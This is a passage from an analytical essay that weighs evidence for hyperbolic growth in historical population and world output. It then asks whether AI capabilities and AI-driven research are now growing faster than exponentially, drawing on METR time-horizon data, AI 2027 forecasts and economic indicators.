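| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.12% | 92 million | 1.33 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 212 million | 0.21 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | 336 million | 0.28 |
| 1500–1750 | 0.21% | 553 million | 0.38 |
| 1750–1850 | 0.51% | 930 million | 0.55 |
| 1850–1900 | 0.81% | 1.5 billion | 0.55 |
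| 1900–1950 | 0.66% | 2.1 billion | 0.31 |
| 1950–1998 | 1.82% | 3.9 billion | 0.47 |

Growth clearly sped up, but "roughly proportional" overstates the fit, since the last column varies by a factor of nine. The column is much steadier from AD 1, the period that von Foerster and his colleagues used. The growth rate also fell by almost two-thirds in the first millennium AD, although there were more people than ever to have ideas.

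Kremer's other test compared isolated societies. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the connected lands of Europe, Asia and Africa. If more people have more ideas, the larger societies should have advanced faster. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's finding that societies with larger initial populations "attained higher technology levels and population densities".

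This comparison is a useful check because it looks at different places at the same date, so it does not depend on the shape of one long curve. However, there were only a handful of isolated societies, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as population. Their ranking supports the idea that a larger population helps technology advance, but it cannot show that doubling the population doubles the growth rate.

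### Curves without an infinite point

Kremer's result depends on people turning every gain in output into more children. Once they stopped doing this, the population could no longer follow the hyperbola. Two researchers proposed curves that describe both the acceleration and the slowdown.

The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza changed the equation for the yearly gain. On a strong hyperbola, C/(T − t), the gain is C/(T − t)², which becomes infinite at T. Kapitza added the square of a fixed time, τ, to the denominator:

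x′ = C / ((T − t)² + τ²)

The extra term makes almost no difference long before T, but near T it limits the yearly gain to C/τ². After T, the gain shrinks symmetrically with its earlier rise. The population reaches half its ceiling of πC/τ at T and approaches the full ceiling afterwards.

With T at 1995, τ at 45 years and C at 163 billion, for example, Kapitza's curve gives 3.3 billion people in 1960, 6.1 billion in 2000 and 7.9 billion in 2026, then levels off towards 11.4 billion. Yakovenko's formula also contains a cut-off time, but in it the population peaks and then declines instead of levelling off.

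The political scientist Rein Taagepera, who had trained as a physicist, built a model in which population and technology speed each other up but the Earth can support only so many people. In its simplest form, his curve is

x = A / ln(B + exp((D − t)/τ))

where A, B, D and τ are constants and B is greater than 1. (The full version raises the logarithm to a power.) Long before the date D, the exponential is so large that B hardly matters. The logarithm is then close to (D − t)/τ, and the curve is a hyperbola. Long after D, the exponential vanishes and the population settles at A/ln B.

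Neither curve would have been much use as a forecast in 1960. The slowdown had not yet begun, and nobody can accurately estimate the constants that control it until it has.

### World product with chance built in

People now have fewer children as they grow richer, but new ideas can still raise output. Roodman therefore applied the hyperbola to world output in his 2020 article, which he described in a post for Open Philanthropy. His data begin in 10,000 BC with four million people producing $400 each, or $1.6 billion at 1990 prices, and end in 2019 at $73.6 trillion.

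Earlier researchers had usually fitted a smooth curve to the data and treated any gap as error. Roodman objected that a plague makes the economy smaller and, if growth depends on size, slows its growth for a long time afterwards. He therefore added a random shock to his model at every moment and let its effects carry forward. He hoped this would make an infinite economy possible but not inevitable.

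He first simulated twenty histories from the same starting point. In one of them output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it had still not done so by AD 5000. Across all possible paths from 10,000 BC, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527. Starting from the actual output of 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output would never become infinite was about 1 in 10^69.

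Such a tiny number cannot be a sensible estimate of what will happen. It holds only if the equation is correct and remains so, and Roodman doesn't believe output can become infinite. He concluded that adding chance had not made the prediction any less impossible.

Roodman also tested where the model fails. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and checked where the actual figure fell among them. He repeated this for other dates. If the model were right, the actual figures would be scattered evenly between the lowest and highest simulated values.

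World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the model's simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. The four figures since 1990 were all low relative to the simulations. The model therefore underestimates the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth.

The second failure is large. Roodman's smooth fitted line, which becomes infinite in 2047, implies world product growth of about 6.4 per cent a year in 2019. Actual world product doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average growth rate of 3.6 per cent a year. The line also puts output at $500 trillion in 2037, almost seven times the 2019 level.

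Roodman answers the charge of mere curve-fitting by arguing that standard economics leads to the same kind of growth if technology depends on investment. His example has four inputs: labour, capital, skills and technology. Each input starts at 1, as does output. If investment doubles the first three, output doubles, as it would if someone built a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles as well, output doubles again, to 4.

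The next round starts with four times as much output to invest, so each input gains 4 instead of 1 and rises from 2 to 6. Because the inputs triple, output rises ninefold, to 36. One more round would bring it to 1,764. Solow's model avoids this acceleration by having technology grow at a fixed rate, regardless of how rich the economy is.

The example leaves out anything an economy uses up. When Roodman added natural resources that growth depletes, output exploded and then collapsed. He did not offer this as a forecast.

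### How good are the early figures?

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made the main case against the hyperbola in a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that the early data are too weak to show whether growth was already accelerating steadily before the Industrial Revolution. In a draft of the review, he wrote that Kremer's main statistical results show only that population growth has increased, which everyone already knew.

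Much of this work relies on figures from the population historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that some were guesses. Roodman quotes them as writing that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson (2000) notes that De Long followed Kremer in using McEvedy and Jones's estimates back to 10,000 BC, and Hanson used De Long's series. These three well-known studies therefore rest on much the same numbers and should not count as three independent tests.

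Estimates of world product add little new information for this period because economists derive them largely from population figures, so errors in those figures carry over.

Errors of 10 per cent, which would be modest for an estimate of world population in the year 1000, could change the answer. DeLong's figures are 265 million people in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 720 million in 1750, so growth appears to have more than doubled, from 0.09 to 0.21 per cent a year. But if the true figure for 1500 is 10 per cent higher and the other two are 10 per cent lower, growth was constant at about 0.13 per cent a year across both periods, as it would be on one of Hanson's steps.

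Garfinkel thought growth in each era was more likely to have been irregular, under a rough upper limit on how fast that kind of economy could grow, than to have followed Hanson's exponentials. He thought growth was especially irregular before farming, because climate and human evolution probably mattered more then than the number of inventors. His review also collected radiocarbon evidence that the shift to farming brought separate bursts of growth in different regions.

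Roodman praised that evidence and conceded it was quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and even that all the episodes are in the past. His own test had shown that the break in the nineteenth century was too large for his model to attribute to ordinary chance. He also admitted that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no more enlightening than informal argument.

Roodman defended the hyperbola on narrower grounds. He noted that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to size, while his own estimate of e for world product was only about 0.55, which still implies infinite output in a finite time. He thought Garfinkel was too hard on Kremer, who had at least checked whether the errors in his equation looked random. He also knew of no simple equation that would produce growth in episodes.

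Roodman's point about e answers the narrow version of Garfinkel's objection but not the broader one. If growth was level for centuries and then jumped, fitting a single value of e to the whole record will still produce a positive number, even though growth never accelerated smoothly. The value also varies with the periods compared. In DeLong's figures, e is about 0.7 when 1950–1998 is compared with the period before 1000 BC, and about 1.3 when it is compared with the first millennium AD.

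The lack of a simple equation for episodes is also weak evidence against them. Farming and industry each had many particular causes, and history need not follow a short formula. Simplicity is a reason to prefer one of two curves that fit equally well, but Roodman's curve fits the largest change in the record poorly.

The figures are good enough to rule out a single exponential. In Roodman's data, world product has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BC, or once every 780 years on average, yet the most recent doubling took 19 years. Even if the starting figure were ten times too high or too low, the average doubling time would still be between about 640 and 990 years.

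### If growth came in steps

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had used the historical acceleration of economic growth to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *A note on historical economic growth*, he asked what would remain of that argument if history were better described as a series of growth modes. He still thought steady acceleration was a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit to the data.

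Karnofsky expected his conclusions to hold in a weaker form. Modern growth is far faster than growth under farming, whether the change was smooth or sudden, so the past few generations are a poor guide to what is normal. That matters because people often demand very strong evidence for any forecast that breaks with a century or more of steady growth. Hanson's modes also point to a dramatic acceleration, though perhaps a later one than Roodman's curve does.

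His other reason was that most economic models predict explosive growth if machines take over both research and the production of goods. This theoretical result did not depend on the historical record, which had only made it more believable.

The reply about steady growth is convincing, since two large changes in the growth rate are enough to show that such changes happen. The claim that another is due this century is harder to support, because it requires growth modes regular enough to extrapolate. If Garfinkel is right that the eras are messy, Karnofsky would have only the economic models and whatever evidence there is that machines can do the work.

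The recent slowdown does not settle the matter either. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BC who extrapolated from the growth of early farming societies would have expected today's population by the year 1000. A strong hyperbola drawn through DeLong's estimates for 1000 BC and AD 1 becomes infinite in about AD 417. Growth slowed instead and did not exceed its old rate until after 1500, but it then rose far higher.

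Roodman likewise wrote that earlier slowdowns had ended in bursts of invention, and that the present one might be permanent or last a century. In Kremer's model, more people produce more ideas, but the UN expects the world's population to stop growing in the 2080s. Another acceleration would need a different source of ideas, and Roodman thought artificial intelligence was the most plausible one.

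## Is progress in AI now faster than exponential?

AI progress has sped up since 2024 on several measures. None covers enough separate periods to show whether the growth rate is still rising, as it would on a hyperbola, or has settled at a higher level, as it would after one of Hanson's steps.

### METR's time horizon

The longest record comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity to measure each task's length, then gives the same tasks to a model. The model succeeds less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results to find the length at which its success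 rate falls to 50 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it had an even chance of finishing a job that would take a person that long. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model could work alone.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024. METR (2026) repeated the measurement that January with more tasks and found that the recent doublings were shorter.

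| Models released | Doubling time, 170 old tasks | Doubling time, 228 new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

These periods overlap, so the three rows are not independent measurements, and comparing separate periods is fairer. In the new figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling every 174 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found a similar change with the old tasks, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025.

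The choice of tasks accounts for some of the speed-up in the table. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

### Three curves through the same points

Shrinking doubling times fit a hyperbola, a double exponential or an exponential whose growth rate rose once. All three curves can pass exactly through the time horizons of GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows what each curve would predict.

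| Curve | Horizon in February 2026 | Horizon in early December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with one change of slope in February 2025 | 8.3 hours | 500 hours |
| Double exponential | 9.0 hours | 7,900 hours |
| Hyperbola | 9.3 hours | Infinite |

The three curves' predictions for the end of 2027 range from three months of full-time work to infinity. But their predictions for February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, differed by only an hour. METR put that model's horizon at 12 hours using all its tasks and at 7.2 hours using only the tasks it keeps private. This measurement is too imprecise to distinguish between the three curves.

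METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola does. However, the comparison stops just before most of the faster growth in 2025, and it doesn't include a double exponential or a change of slope. Later data don't settle the question either. Poleg gives METR's doubling times with data up to April 2026 as about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023, both only slightly shorter than in January.

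### The March correction and the missing long tasks

In March, METR (2026) described a mistake that had made growth look too fast. A penalty in its program made each fitted curve slightly too shallow, which tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost nothing, the doubling time between them would lengthen from 113 to 130 days.

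The remaining uncertainty is larger than the correction. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR's analyst changed all those failures to successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it stays above 50 per cent up to longer task lengths.

METR also doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people. It thinks its estimates for the longest tasks are probably too high, because errors tend to exaggerate extreme values. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60 per cent. Like the March mistake, this error mainly affects the newest models, so it could make a steady exponential appear to bend upwards.

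The enlarged collection had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. None took longer than 30 hours. When a model can do almost everything in the collection, its estimated horizon depends mostly on how the fitted curve extends past the longest task. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The three curves separate clearly only at horizons of hundreds of hours, and METR had no tasks that long.

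Growth rates are more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and recent progress would be faster than the figures suggest. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to check this.

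METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published on 20 November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to MIT Technology Review's account, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to investigate is part of research, so a time horizon measured on tasks with clear answers may overstate how close AI is to doing research alone.

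### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, drew attention to the possibility that the time horizon was growing superexponentially. In one version of its forecast, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total.

The forecasters argued that an infinite horizon is physically possible. A system that could complete at least half of all tasks, however long, would have an infinite horizon by definition, without needing infinite speed or knowledge. They also thought that later doublings might require fewer new skills. Someone who can manage a one-month project may need to learn little more to manage a two-month one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks might require a new ability.

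The first argument is right about the definition. If a small improvement raised a model's success rate on very long tasks from 49 to 51 per cent, its horizon could jump from a finite length to infinity while its abilities barely changed. For the same reason, an infinite horizon would not imply that economic output or the speed of research had become infinite. The argument also does not establish how the horizon would grow before becoming infinite, since it could grow exponentially for years and then jump.

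In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast's models, arguing that the reasons for expecting acceleration did not justify this equation and that the curve fitted the past poorly when extended backwards. The date on which the curve becomes infinite also depends only on how long the first doubling takes and how much each later one shrinks, so a starting horizon of one second and a starting horizon of one hour would become infinite on the same day. The forecasters accepted some of the corrections and later built a new model, but still thought that growth could be superexponential.

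titotal's objection to the equation is convincing. Ten per cent was a judgement, and with 5 per cent the wait would be 100 months. But the objection doesn't show that the horizon will keep growing exponentially, because a poor argument for a particular curve is not evidence for another.

Early data fell short of the superexponential forecast. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that GPT-5 could complete 25-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time. A reader replied that the forecasters' superexponential line reached four hours by the end of that year, and could not see how any model would get there in time. None did, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, only a few months late. A single delay of this kind is compatible with both exponential and superexponential growth.

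Naam himself objects that the benchmark doesn't describe real work. Using figures from OpenAI and Google on how well their AI agents do internal research tasks, he estimates a horizon at 80 per cent success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The horizons predicted from the models' scores on general benchmarks are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

A constant gap would not change the shape of growth, but Naam also finds that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains in seven months, but two measurements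 cannot show whether progress sped up between them. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

The *AI 2027* team has become more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. One of their simpler methods extends the recent pace of progress without any further acceleration and still gives a date by the end of 2027, so their conclusion no longer depends on the superexponential curve.

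### Straight lines on a constructed scale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. This rise is close to a straight line, which might suggest that progress isn't accelerating.

The meaning of the line depends on how much improvement each point represents. Naam's rule of thumb is that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success, so at 14.5 points a year the horizon would double every 126 days. The index would then grow linearly while the horizon grew exponentially. If five points later came to represent two doublings instead of one, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially even though the index still rose in a straight line.

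Lifland and colleagues think something similar is happening to AI's usefulness in research. They infer that each extra point on the index has recently sped up software research by a larger factor than earlier points did. A scale with no natural unit therefore cannot show whether progress is exponential, for the same reason that measures of intelligence could not. It can still show a change of pace, as long as a point means roughly the same thing before and after.

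OpenAI has proposed using log-perplexity, which has a more definite unit and measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds little difference on OpenAI's chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and then a large improvement up to GPT-6.2.

This abrupt change could look like the start of a hyperbola, but the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training. OpenAI also tested the models on a small amount of text. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it is possible.

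### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The models of self-improvement described earlier predict superexponential growth only if AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR was examining the company's internal data at the time and published its conclusions on 5 November.

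METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied results from unreleased models.

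The estimate comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's early models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

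The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in pace before or after it. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in thezvi's view, made that reading untenable. Few people outside Anthropic can check this, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

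METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings can be partly right, since companies can also increase spending on things other than training compute, such as staff, data and experiments.

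Lifland and colleagues translate METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This is less than a doubling, so it doesn't directly contradict what Anthropic had reported in September. It still surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 per cent.

Anthropic and METR disagreed more clearly about how close the company's models were to its early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

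People who use AI at work report far larger effects. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought. Kwa (2026) instead used the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, given standard economic assumptions and code of similar quality. Others at METR disagree with him.

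Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output may not double the pace of progress, because experiments still need computers and people duplicate one another's work, as Trammell pointed out. Lifland and colleagues likewise stress that a 1.7-fold increase in overall progress is much more significant than a 1.7-fold increase in employees' productivity.

METR's estimate compares average rates before and after October 2025. A growth rate that doubled once and then stayed constant would give the same result as one that was still rising. The best evidence for continuing feedback is METR's judgement that AI's contribution has been growing. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident in this and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. However, Infobae reports METR's warning that progress from 2023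 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is only a recovery.

### Has the economy begun to accelerate?

The revenue of AI companies has grown at an increasing rate. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026.

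Todd's explanation does not require feedback. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. Hanson's sum of several exponentials bends upwards in the same way. If both companies kept to their trends, the combined rate would level off at about tenfold a year and never become infinite.

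In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in the economy as a whole. He asked whether information technology could replace other goods and inputs in a way that would make productivity growth accelerate. On the demand side, people would have to spend a growing share of their money on the products that improve fastest. On the supply side, computers and software would have to replace labour easily enough that their share of income kept rising.

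Most of his tests gave evidence against an approaching singularity. People tended to spend a smaller share of their income on goods whose prices fell quickly, which is the demand side of the Baumol effect. Productivity growth was not accelerating. The share of income going to capital and the share of information technology within capital had both risen, as the theory requires, but so slowly that any singularity based on them would be many decades away.

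More recent growth figures do not change that conclusion. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, below the average of 3.7 per cent between 2000 and 2019. American output per hour grew by 2 to 3 per cent in 2024, faster than in the 2010s but no faster than during the computer boom around 2000, which ended without a lasting acceleration.

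But these tests might give little warning. Suppose that an industry makes up 0.1 per cent of the world economy and grows tenfold a year, without taking business from other industries. It would add about 0.9 percentage points to world growth in the first year, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year, and about 9 points in the second.
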